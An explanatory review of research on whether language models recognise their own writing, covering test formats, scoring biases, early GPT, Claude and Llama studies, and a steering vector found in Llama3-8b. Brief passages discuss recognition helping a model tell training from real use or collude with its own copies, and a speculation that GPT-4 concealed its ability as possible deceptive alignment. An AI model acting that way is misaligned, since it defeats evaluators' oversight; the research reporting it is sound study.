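# Do language models recognise their own writing better as they grow, and do findings on Llama hold for Claude and GPT?

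## What self-text recognition is and how it is tested

Self-text recognition is a language model's ability to distinguish its own text from text written by people or other models. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that one small model from Meta could tell its own writing from human writing. At the end of the paper, they wrote that they expected their findings to apply to larger models and to models outside Meta's Llama family, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT.

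The prediction contains three claims, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

- The ability grows with scale, so that larger models recognise their own text better than smaller ones do.
- Claude and GPT models have the ability too, once their makers have trained them as assistants.
- What Ackerman and Panickssery found inside Llama, above all a pattern of internal activity that steers the model's answers about authorship, exists in other models and does the same work there.

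They predicted only that their findings about "self-recognition ability" would carry over, so the claim about internals goes slightly beyond their wording. But the safety uses they propose, such as resistance to prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, would require that claim to be true of the models people actually use.

Ackerman and Nina Panickssery based the prediction on two earlier studies and one experiment of their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and used Claude 2 only to supply some of the comparison texts. Laine and colleagues (2024) found self-text recognition in several larger models, though *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their results as mixed across models. In their own experiment, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery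 gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 one test on one dataset, and it did better than Llama3-8b. These results provide some evidence about GPT, very little about Claude, and none about what happens inside either.

Developers use language models to judge other models' answers, and a judge that recognises its own text may favour it, which researchers call self-preference. Recognition is also a form of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. Ackerman and Panickssery worry that such knowledge could help a model tell whether it is in training or in real use, or collude with copies of itself.

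### Base models, post-training and open weights

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. It first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict a very large body of existing text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled role as an assistant. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model never encounters the consequences of its own output during pretraining. It may well encounter the output of other models, because pretraining data includes machine-generated text, as St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. So a base model can learn something about how AI systems write without ever encountering its own writing.

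Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Makers draw on several methods and often apply them one after another:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, which it learns to imitate.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it on people's judgments of answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate model to assign rewards.
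- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and researchers can download a copy from each stage.

Post-training methods differ in how much of its own writing the model sees. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the training rewards some of them. SFT and DPO can run entirely on stored answers by people or other models. This difference matters for recognition because Ackerman and Panickssery think that Llama3-8b-Instruct learned its own style from exposure to its own output in post-training. A rival view, described as influential in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), is that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches a model what format and style to respond in. On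 that view, a base model might already have the information it needs to recognise its own writing but fail to use it when asked.

Whether researchers can tell these explanations apart depends on their access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Llama, record its internal activity as it processes a text, alter that activity, and compare the base model with the assistant. Most Claude and GPT models are closed, so researchers can only send text to the maker's service and get text back, sometimes with token probabilities. Ackerman and Panickssery chose Llama3-8b partly because it was open-weight, and partly because it was small, cheap to run and strong for its size.

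Makers of closed models also seldom publish parameter counts, so researchers who want to compare Claude, GPT and Llama by size need a substitute measure. St. Amand and colleagues use Arena Elo, a capability score computed from people's votes between pairs of model answers. Better training can raise a model's score without changing its size, so a correlation with Arena Elo is weaker evidence about size than it may seem.

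### The two formats and the choice of comparison text

Every test has a writing stage and a recognition stage. In the writing stage, researchers give the model a task and keep its answer. Ackerman and Panickssery asked for summaries of articles and for continuations of texts that a person had begun. In the recognition stage, researchers show the model its answer in a new conversation, with no record that it wrote it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive capabilities in language models, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution", in which the model can use only the regularities of the text.

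In the pairwise format, researchers show a model two texts and ask which one it wrote. St. Amand and colleagues give the model the original request and two numbered responses, explain that it produced one of them in another conversation and that a different language model produced the other, and ask it to answer only "1" or "2". In the individual format, researchers show the model one text and ask whether it wrote it. St. Amand and colleagues also tell the model that the text comes from a set of responses, half of which are its own. Without this information, a model could reasonably answer "no" every time, since it wrote almost none of the text in the world.

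Pairwise tests are generally easier because the model sees about twice as much text and can compare the two responses. The model must also pick exactly one text as its own, so a general tendency to deny authorship cannot affect the result.

St. Amand and colleagues also varied where the text appears. In a chat model's input, special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Researchers can put the candidate text in the user's message, as outside material, or in an assistant turn, as though the model had just produced it. Nearly all earlier studies of self-text recognition put it in the user's message.

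Researchers must also choose whose text to compare with the model's own. Laine and colleagues used human text, Bai and colleagues (below) used other models' text, and Panickssery and colleagues used both. Models usually find it easier to tell their own text from human text. Ackerman and Panickssery plausibly suggest that this is because assistants go through similar post-training, which makes them sound unlike people and rather like each other. But success against human text is harder to interpret, because a model that knows it is an AI, and knows what AI writing looks like, can pass without being able to tell its own answers from other chatbots'. Researchers who use other models' text have to decide how narrowly to define "self". It can mean the same model, any model of the same family, or AI in general, and an older Claude counts as "other" only under the first definition.

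### Scoring, position bias and attribution bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the prompt. A model that always answers "1" is right when its own text comes first, but wrong when the researchers swap the two texts and ask again. Its score is (1 + 0) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. Without the swap, a test that always put the model's own text first would have given it 100%. Panickssery and colleagues tested this case by training GPT-3.5 to always output "1", and it scored 0.5 on both of their news datasets.

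Ordinary models show the bias too. When Panickssery and colleagues reversed the order of the texts, GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. These figures are averages over questions about authorship and questions about quality.

The same responses can give different accuracy figures, depending on how a study scores those reversals. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, GPT-4 picked its own text in both orders for 53.8% of pairs and the other text in both orders for 15.1%, and it changed its choice between orders for the remaining 31.1%. If each reversal counts as one right answer and one wrong one, accuracy is 69%. If reversals are excluded as ambiguous, accuracy is 53.8 / (53.8 + 15.1) = 78%. Panickssery and colleagues' main measure uses token probabilities instead of the bare answers. It takes the probability the model gives to the label of its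 own text, relative to the other label, and averages it over the two orders, which gives 67%.

In the individual format, the equivalent problem is attribution bias, a tendency to claim or reject nearly every text regardless of who wrote it. A model with this bias can still score well on plain accuracy. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested each of ten models on a collection to which all ten had contributed equally, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The usual remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for the model's own texts and for the others, then average the two. For example, a model that claims 90% of its own texts and 80% of other authors' texts is right on 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it scores (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 55%. The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

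| Own texts claimed | Others' texts claimed | Plain accuracy, if one text in ten is the model's own | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 27% | 55% |
| 55% | 45% | 55% | 55% |

The balanced score also gives the last two models the same result. Laubrock uses a finer method from psychology, signal detection theory, which separates a judge's sensitivity (how well it tells the two kinds of text apart) from its criterion (how readily it says "yes"). The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(own texts claimed) − z(others' texts claimed), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the model at 90% and 80%, this gives 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. For the model at 55% and 45%, it gives 0.13 + 0.13, or about 0.25. By this measure, the model that over-claims is better at telling the texts apart. Laubrock adds that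 bias alone cannot push sensitivity below chance. If a model claims other authors' texts more often than its own, some feature of the texts is misleading it.

Token probabilities can also reveal a preference that doesn't show in the answers. For the individual format, Ackerman and Panickssery record the probability of "Yes" after the model's own text and after another author's text, and count how often the first is higher. Suppose a model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.97 for its own text and 0.93 for a person's. It answers "Yes" to both, so its answers score 50%. If the same small gap appeared in every pair, Ackerman and Panickssery's measure would give it 100%. St. Amand and colleagues score the answers themselves, so percentages from the two individual tests are not comparable. The answer-based score may be the only one available for a closed model whose service returns only text.

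### Recognising a style and telling two texts apart

A good score shows that a model separated its own texts from the others, but not how. Ackerman and Panickssery distinguish "true" self-recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own writing style, from mere discrimination, which relies on any consistent difference between two sets of texts or on one set reading more like human writing.

If a model's summaries are longer than people's, almost any reader could separate the two by length. To identify its own, the model also needs the information that it tends to write at length. Without that information it has to guess, and if it guesses the same way each time, it will score close to 100% or close to 0%. Length did differ in most of Ackerman and Panickssery's datasets, and they cut the texts to equal length before their main comparisons.

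Cutting texts to the same length removes length as a cue but leaves others, including perplexity and quality. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, so it could do well by claiming whatever it finds predictable, without knowing its own style. Some models also appear to claim whichever text seems better, which is known as the quality heuristic. A model that does this tends to be right only when it writes better than the models it is compared with.

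The individual format rules out some of these strategies because there is no second text to compare. A model could still rely on familiarity, claiming as its own whatever least resembles the human writing it saw in pretraining. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore gave the same test to the Llama3-8b base model, which was pretrained on the same human writing. If familiarity were enough, the base model should have done as well as the assistant, but it performed at chance.

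## The first comparisons of GPT, Claude and Llama 2, 2023 to 2024

Researchers began testing whether commercial chatbots could recognise their own writing in 2023, using models that their makers have long since replaced. The early results conflicted on whether recognition improved with scale. GPT-3.5 recognised its own fables far better than GPT-4 did, but in a study eight months later, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on news summaries. Two of these early studies included Claude, but Ackerman and Panickssery cited neither when they wrote about Claude.

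### Fables, where GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues (2023), in *Turing Mirror*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 at a hackathon and presented the result as research in progress. They took 189 short fables by human authors, each with a stated moral, from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. They asked each model to write a new fable of up to ten sentences for each moral, then used GPT-3.5 to remove any extra text around the machine-written fables.

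Each model compared its own fables with the human ones and with those of each of the other two models. It also compared the human fables with those of each of the other two models. These five pairings, each covering 189 fables in both orders, gave 1,890 comparisons per model. GPT-3.5 was right in 64.8% of them, Claude 2 in 50.8% and GPT-4 in 36.7%.

Those totals are a poor measure of how well models recognise their own writing, because in 756 of the 1,890 comparisons the judge had written neither fable. The results for each task, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues corrected for position bias, are more informative.

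| Judge | Own fable or a human's | Own fable or another model's | Human's fable or another model's | All comparisons, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 34.5% | 64.8% |
| Claude 2 | 63.0% | 53.7% | 47.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4 | near 50% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 36.7% |

GPT-3.5's total score understates its lead, because it lost most of its points on the task that did not involve its own writing. It almost never mistook a human fable for its own. Claude 2 clearly beat chance only when comparing its own fables with human ones. It also had the strongest position bias of the three models, favouring the second fable. This kind of bias pulls scores towards 50%, so it may have hidden some of Claude 2's ability.

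To correct for position bias, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues took a model's accuracy on the pairs in which fable 1 was the right answer and subtracted the amount by which its overall share of "fable 1" answers exceeded one half. A model that was right on 70% of those pairs but answered "fable 1" 80% of the time overall would have an adjusted accuracy of 0.70 − (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.40. If it answered "fable 1" only 40% of the time overall, its adjusted accuracy would be 0.70 − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.80. They did the same for fable 2 and averaged the two results.

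This is really the ordinary average over the two orders, written in a different way. Let a be the accuracy when the right fable comes first and b the accuracy when it comes second. If each case occurs equally often and every answer names one of the two fables, the model answers "fable 1" in a share (a + 1 − b)/2 of cases. The adjusted accuracy is then

a − [(a + 1 − b)/2 − 1/2] = (a + b)/2.

In the first example b has to be 0.10, since the average of 0.70 and 0.10 is 0.40. Position bias alone would give an average of 50%, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 scored 34.9% at telling its own fables from other models'. GPT-4's answers must have depended on some real difference between the fables, and it chose the wrong fable more often than the right one.

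Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues offered two guesses. One was that newer models imitate human writing better, so their fables resemble human ones while GPT-3.5's stand out. That would make GPT-3.5's task easier and could explain why GPT-4 scored near 50% against human fables, but it doesn't explain a score well below 50%.

Their other guess, which they marked as very speculative, was that GPT-4 could recognise its own text but was not "willing" to say so. They thought this might hint at deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims or abilities from the people testing it. They pointed out that GPT-4 scored near chance only on the task whose introductory prompt did not contain the word "AI". This is weak evidence, because the task changed along with the word and either could have made the difference. A model that misread the cues would also get the same scores as one that hid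 its knowledge. They suggested follow-up experiments on GPT-4 and a study of how model size and the amount of RLHF affect recognition.

### Essays, where Claude disowned its own

Four months later, in December 2023, Caiado and Hahsler published *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models*, which tested ChatGPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, then Google's chatbot. They wanted a way to catch AI-written coursework, so their main test compared each chatbot's writing only with human writing. Each chatbot wrote a one-paragraph essay of up to 250 words on each of 50 topics. They collected 50 human-written passages on the same topics from the BBC's website.

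They used the individual format. In a new session, they asked the chatbot to check whether a paragraph "matches your text patterns and choice of words" and to respond TRUE or FALSE. This question is about style, so authorship has to be inferred. They also had each chatbot paraphrase its own essays and repeated the test on the paraphrases. The rates they published correspond to the following counts.

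| Chatbot | Own essays claimed, of 50 | Own paraphrases claimed, of 50 | Human passages claimed, of 50 | Accuracy with essays | Accuracy with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 48 | 46 | 4 | 94% | 92% |
| ChatGPT | 45 | 20 | 12 | 83% | 58% |
| Claude | 2 | 40 | 7 | 45% | 83% |

Caiado and Hahsler concluded that Claude could not detect its own text. The essays alone support that conclusion, since Claude claimed to have written more of the human passages than of its own essays. But it also claimed 40 of its 50 paraphrases, far more than chance would explain. So Claude had no general habit of denying authorship, and something about the paraphrases changed its answers. The essays and paraphrases differed little on obvious measurements. The essays averaged 206 words and the paraphrases 187, with sentences of about 17 words in both.

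Caiado and Hahsler's main explanation was that Claude's essays contained fewer traces of machine writing. Results from ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, initially supported this. Its accuracy was 78% on Bard's essays, 66% on ChatGPT's and only 40% on Claude's. However, it did no better on Claude's paraphrases (38%), most of which Claude identified as its own. ChatGPT also labelled 30 of Claude's 50 essays as AI-written when asked whether a human or an AI wrote them. Claude had answered a different question, but ChatGPT's results show that the essays did contain something a chatbot could detect.

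Bard's 94% is also hard to interpret, because Bard may have relied on its essays' unusual formatting rather than their wording. Its essays averaged 292 words and about eleven line breaks, although the prompt had asked for a single paragraph. ChatGPT's and Claude's essays contained no line breaks, and the human passages averaged 348 words and about six breaks. Caiado and Hahsler did not control for length or layout.

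Caiado and Hahsler had a theoretical reason to expect success. A language model computes the probability of each next token, so it could in principle check whether a text is consistent with its own predictions. But they noted that those predictions depend on the original request, which the test left out. Panickssery and colleagues also note that a model asked whether it wrote a text has no explicit access to measures like perplexity. The probabilities play a part in producing its answer, but it isn't given their values.

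The study provides almost no evidence about the effect of model size because it compared one chatbot from each of three companies. Any difference between them could come from training, formatting or the version online that September.

### News summaries, where GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5

Panickssery and colleagues published the first version of their paper in April 2024. They took 1,000 articles from XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and 1,000 from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles with three or four lines of highlights. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Each model wrote its own summaries under strict length limits, such as 30 words for a BBC article. The researchers also removed bullet points and matched the punctuation and capitals to those of the human summaries, which left fewer superficial cues than in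 the essay study.

They reported that GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its summaries from those of the other two models and of people. The table gives each model's pairwise scores for each dataset, before any model was trained for the task. Each score is the average probability the judge gave to its own summary. The last three columns show how swapping the order of the two summaries affected the bare answers on the CNN and Daily Mail pairs.

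| Judge | Score, BBC | Score, CNN and Daily Mail | Chose own text in both orders | Chose the other text in both orders | Changed its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.747 | 59.5% | 2.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.481 | 14.9% | 23.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When GPT-4 chose the same text in both orders on these pairs, it was almost always right. GPT-3.5 chose the wrong text in both orders more often than it chose the right one in both. Llama 2 chose the same position in both orders for every pair, so its score of 0.505 reflects only small shifts in probability that never changed an answer.

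The averages also combine very different results for different comparison texts. All three judges found human summaries the easiest to distinguish from their own, and Llama 2 could distinguish only those. GPT-3.5 had difficulty telling its summaries from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's. This surprised Panickssery and colleagues, who had expected recognition to become easier as the other model became less similar.

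One possible reason for GPT-4's lead is that it wrote the best summaries. In the later NeurIPS version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues added ratings by human annotators, who preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. They preferred GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. The quality heuristic would therefore have helped GPT-4 and hurt Llama 2. The human preferences were modest, but the heuristic depends on which summary the judge itself considers better. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which summary it preferred, its average score for its own was 0.71 on the BBC articles and 0.91 on the CNN and Daily Mail ones, higher than its recognition score in both cases.

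Information about authorship can also change GPT-4's judgment of quality. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On the BBC articles, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with true labels to 0.32 with false ones, so it mostly favoured whichever summary was labelled as its own. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the swap lowered its preference only from 0.94 to 0.89, so something in the summaries themselves mattered far more than the labels. These tests don't show how much of GPT-4's success at recognition came from quality.

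In the individual format, only GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others'. The score is the probability a model gave to "Yes, I wrote this" for its own summary, divided by the sum of that probability and the one it gave for the other author's summary, so 0.5 means the model did not distinguish between them. GPT-4 scored about 0.71 against human summaries on both datasets, and between 0.53 and 0.64 against other models' summaries. Llama 2 stayed within 0.01 of 0.5 against every source. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 against human summaries of BBC articles and close to 0.5 otherwise.

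However, when asked whether it had written a summary, GPT-4 gave "Yes" an average probability below 0.20 for every source, including itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias, with averages above 0.70 for every source. GPT-4's answers alone would not have shown its ability to recognise its own writing, since almost all of them would have been "No". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had no token probabilities for their fable test, which they listed as a limitation.

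### Why the fables and the summaries disagree

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge in both versions that their ranking of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicts the one from the fables, which they take as a sign that researchers need to test more kinds of text. GPT-3.5 is the only model that judged in all three studies, and its scores for telling its own writing from human writing vary widely. It scored 98.4% on fables and 83% on essays, but 0.58 and 0.52 on summaries in the individual format. The measures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that longer and less standardised texts made the task easier for GPT-3.5.

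Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did worse on the longer texts. The studies also used different prompts and different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used 0.75 to make the fables more creative, while Panickssery and colleagues used zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words. Neither group tried its own prompt on the other kind of text, so the cause of the reversal remains unknown.

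This leaves only one comparison within a single company's models to test the prediction about scale, and two studies found opposite results. The summary study included a third judge, Llama 2, but in only one size. Llama 2's low scores fit the idea that small models recognise themselves poorly, but it also differed from the GPT models in its maker and training.

### What the cited studies covered

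Ackerman and Panickssery wrote in October 2024 that earlier work suggested Claude and GPT models had "comparable self-text recognition abilities to Llama ones", and that these abilities increase with scale. Of the two studies they cited, the one by Panickssery and colleagues provides no evidence about Claude's ability, because both the April 2024 and NeurIPS versions used Claude 2 only as a source of text.

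| Study | Models that judged | Models that only supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 | None |
| Caiado and Hahsler | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard, Claude | None |
| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Claude 2 |

Ackerman and Panickssery report that Laine and colleagues asked models to continue a human text and then to recognise their own continuation, a harder task than recognising summaries. Several larger models succeeded, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not. St. Amand and colleagues add that the test was pairwise and that multiple models scored above chance. Neither description mentions a Claude model or gives a score. Even if Claude was among the successful models, it only had to distinguish its own text from human text.

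"Comparable" is also a strange description of the GPT results. On the news summaries, GPT-3.5 did about as well as Llama 2, close to chance, while GPT-4 did far better. If Llama 2 is the standard, a comparable model can at best distinguish its own text from a person's.

Evidence about Claude as a judge was mixed at the time. Claude 2 scored 63.0% at telling its own fables from human ones and 53.7% at telling them from other models' fables. The September 2023 version of Claude judged that it had not written 48 of its 50 essays, but recognised most of its paraphrases as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery cite neither study, so their claim about Claude depended on their own small test of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and whatever Laine and colleagues had found. Broader evidence came only with later comparisons, such as that of St. Amand and colleagues, which used four Claude models and five OpenAI models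 as judges.

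## Llama3-8b with and without assistant training, and a check on Claude Sonnet 3.5

Ackerman and Panickssery tested fewer models than the earlier groups but examined one of them much more closely. They compared Llama3-8b-Instruct, which Meta trained as an assistant, with Llama3-8b, the base model it started from. The two have the same size and pretraining, so any difference between their scores must come from post-training, and the comparison provides no direct evidence about scale. Both models are open-weight, so the researchers could also look for the internal activity behind the answers and change it.

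### Scores with and without assistant training

They used four datasets of human writing, each with a task that Llama could also do. CNN and XSUM are news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used. DOLLY contains requests to summarise Wikipedia articles or extract information from them, with human-written answers. SAD, which Laine and colleagues compiled, contains passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act, and Llama had to continue each one from its opening. The study used 1,188 texts from DOLLY and 1,000 from each of the other datasets.

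At the recognition stage, the prompt included the original article or opening and the writing instructions along with the text. This meant the model could judge a summary by which facts it included as well as by its wording.

The table gives results in the individual format, with human text for comparison. Each score is the share of pairs in which the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human text. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the chat model saw only the text, without the article, opening or instructions. That test also included answers to questions from the website Quora.

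| Dataset | What Llama wrote | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Three or four highlights of a news article | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | One-sentence summary of a BBC article | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| DOLLY | Summary of, or facts from, a Wikipedia article | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| SAD | Continuation of a human text | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Quora | Answer to a question | – | – | 62.3% |

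With the context included, the chat model beat chance on CNN, XSUM and SAD, while the base model did not beat chance on any dataset. The chat model's advantage was modest. On CNN, it gave its own summary the higher probability in about 57 of every 100 pairs.

The percentages and p-values for the two models fit a test on 400 pairs per dataset. With n pairs, a score s lies

z = (s − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

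standard errors from chance, which gives 2.9 for CNN and 0.9 for DOLLY. Each score has a margin of error of about five points either way. The chat model's 52.3% on DOLLY could therefore mean no ability at all, or an ability as strong as its CNN score suggests. At an earlier stage of the project, the researchers had obtained 58 to 83% in this format, so the scores also seem to depend on details of the procedure.

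Removing the context made almost no difference on SAD, where the texts were about 400 tokens long. On the much shorter summaries, the chat model no longer beat chance, and on XSUM its score fell significantly below 50%. Without the article, it was more likely to claim a single sentence written by a person than one it had written itself. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the model normally uses the context to override this surface impression. If so, the model could have reached its 61.0% on XSUM by checking whether a summary contained the facts it would have selected itself, so the score does not measure how well it recognises a style.

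The scores also depend on counting small differences in probability. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counted only the answers Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of the same size, gave when tested on recognising its own writing. The test used responses to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Llama was right 45% of the time when the other responses came from people, and about 50% of the time when they came from ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek. A small Llama may lean slightly towards its own text, but not strongly enough to decide its answers.

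A larger Llama did much better. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) used the same protocol with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters. It claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and human ones with a probability near zero. This fits the prediction about scale, although the test used only about 30 summaries of each kind and the two models come from different Llama releases. The larger model claimed summaries by its own base model about as confidently, so it seems to have recognised text it could have written, which is a looser standard than recognising text it did write.

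### What length and perplexity explain

In the pairwise format, Llama3-8b-Instruct at first did better than Ackerman and Panickssery expected. It could tell its own texts from human ones on all four datasets, and from other models' texts on all but SAD. The other models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and two sizes of Llama 2. The researchers then noticed that Llama3's texts often differed in length from the others and that its choices partly followed length.

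The table compares Llama's texts with human ones. A positive correlation with length means Llama favoured its own text more when that text was relatively long. A model that picked the more predictable text as its own would show a negative correlation with perplexity.

| Dataset | Median length of Llama's text relative to the person's | Correlation of choice with length | Pairs in which Llama's text had lower perplexity | Correlation of choice with perplexity |
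|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.5 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.04 |
| XSUM | 1.5 | 0.21 | 54% | −0.01 |
| DOLLY | 0.71 | 0.41 | 64% | 0.06 |
| SAD | 1.4 | 0.03 | 99% | −0.04 |

They equalised length in two ways, either by keeping only texts that happened to be equally long or by cutting every text to the same number of characters. They cut the human texts too, so that an abrupt ending would not reveal the author. Both methods gave similar results, and they used the cut texts from then on because this left them with more data.

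Llama could still tell its own texts from human ones, though mostly less well than before. Earlier in the project, its accuracy after such controls was estimated at roughly 66 to 73%. Its accuracy rose on DOLLY, where the human answers were longer and Llama's preference for length had misled it. Llama lost most of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other models, except the Llama base model, whose text sometimes breaks down in ways that are easy to spot.

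Ackerman and Panickssery consider this pattern consistent with real self-recognition, but a model that could only tell AI writing from human writing would produce it too. The rest of the study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it compares the model's writing only with human texts.

Perplexity was the other cue they checked. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)),

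where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. On SAD, the perplexity of Llama's continuation was typically about a ninth of the human one's. If Llama had always claimed the text with lower perplexity, it would have been right on 99% of the SAD pairs and 80% of the CNN pairs.

Llama's answers hardly followed this cue. Across all the comparisons, including those with other models' texts, the correlation never exceeded 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the answers. Most of the correlations also had the wrong sign, so Llama was slightly more inclined to claim its own text when that text was less predictable. In most cases it did worse than it would have by relying on perplexity alone.

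G. found a similar separation in the 70-billion-parameter model. Famous texts, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, were highly predictable to the model, but it did not claim to have written them. These results are evidence against the idea that the model simply claims any text it can predict well, though a companion paper by G. and Lindsey gives a larger role to output entropy, a related measure.

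### The argument that Llama learned from its own output

Ackerman and Panickssery reach their explanation mainly by elimination. They rule out familiarity with human writing because the base model fails at the task, and perplexity because the correlations are weak. This leaves the chat model's exposure to its own output during post-training as the most likely source of its ability.

The base model could also barely tell the chat model's texts from human ones. This counts against one explanation they considered for its failure, that its own writing is too varied to recognise. If that were the reason, it should have found the chat model's more uniform writing easier to pick out.

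Their most direct evidence is how the two models used length. On CNN and XSUM, the base model also wrote longer summaries than people did, but it attributed the longer summary to the other author, so it did worse with full-length texts than with shortened ones. The chat model correctly treated the longer summary as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the base model detected the difference but misinterpreted it, while the chat model had learned that it tends to write at length. If so, shortening the texts removed a superficial cue but also kept the chat model from using some real knowledge of its own writing.

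The DOLLY results are evidence against that account. Llama's answers there were usually shorter than people's, yet its choices favoured longer answers more strongly than on any other dataset. A model with accurate information about its own answers would have favoured the shorter ones. The chat model may have learned a crude rule that long texts are its own. Or it may prefer longer answers and identify the ones it prefers as its own, which would be a version of the quality heuristic.

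More seriously, they inferred the effect of exposure without measuring or varying exposure. Post-training also teaches a model to answer questions, gives it an identity as an AI assistant and makes its style more uniform. Any of these changes could raise its score. In the individual format, the base model identified nearly every text as its own, so it may not have been responding to the question in any useful way. It could have had information about authorship and still scored 50%. That would fit the rival view that post-training mainly teaches a model to use information it already has.

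The Llama comparison includes only the base model and the finished assistant. A better experiment would compare two assistants with the same amount of post-training, only one of which had learned from its own answers.

G.'s experiments show more clearly that the recognised "self" is the assistant's usual way of writing. G. had the 70-billion-parameter model write summaries in various characters, then asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. It answered yes with a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same parameters had produced both. Post-training creates the assistant, so this supports a link to post-training in general, but the model could have learned that style from other people's example answers as well as from its own.

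Llama3-8b-Instruct could not explain whatever it had learned. When the researchers showed it a recipe it had written, it denied authorship, saying that it does not usually provide specific recipes. When they showed it two news summaries it had not written, it claimed one as its own, citing the concise and straightforward style, and rejected the other, which it described in much the same terms. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

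### The internal "self" vector

Ackerman and Panickssery next looked for the basis of these judgments inside the chat model. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A direction in this space of numbers, or vector, can correspond to a concept. Researchers can then strengthen or remove the concept by adding the vector or taking it out. They constructed a vector for self-authorship in four steps:

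1. They selected 734 pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a person, that Llama had judged correctly and confidently in the individual format.
2. They asked about these texts again, with two lettered answers such as "Someone else" and "Me". They varied the wording and which letter meant which answer. Llama was right about 68% of the time, and they kept the 290 pairs in which it judged both texts correctly.
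3. They recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last ten tokens of each prompt. They averaged the values for Llama's texts and subtracted the average for human texts, which gave a vector v at each layer and position. They then scaled it to length 1.
4. They built a "nuisance" vector n from simple prompts that asked for outputs such as "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and "I" or "He". They removed its contribution by calculating v − (v·n)n, with n also scaled to length 1. This was meant to leave the idea of authorship without a preference for particular words or letters.

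In all 290 pairs, Llama had classified its own text as its own and the person's text as not its own. The vector therefore combines the difference in who wrote the text with the difference in the answer Llama was about to give, and this procedure can't separate the two.

The researchers first tested the vector by adding multiples of it to the residual stream while the model answered. The effect was strongest around layer 16, near the middle of the network. With suitable multipliers, Llama answered that it had written every text, including those by people. When they subtracted the vector, it answered that it had written none. The vector also worked on the Quora answers, which they had not used to build it.

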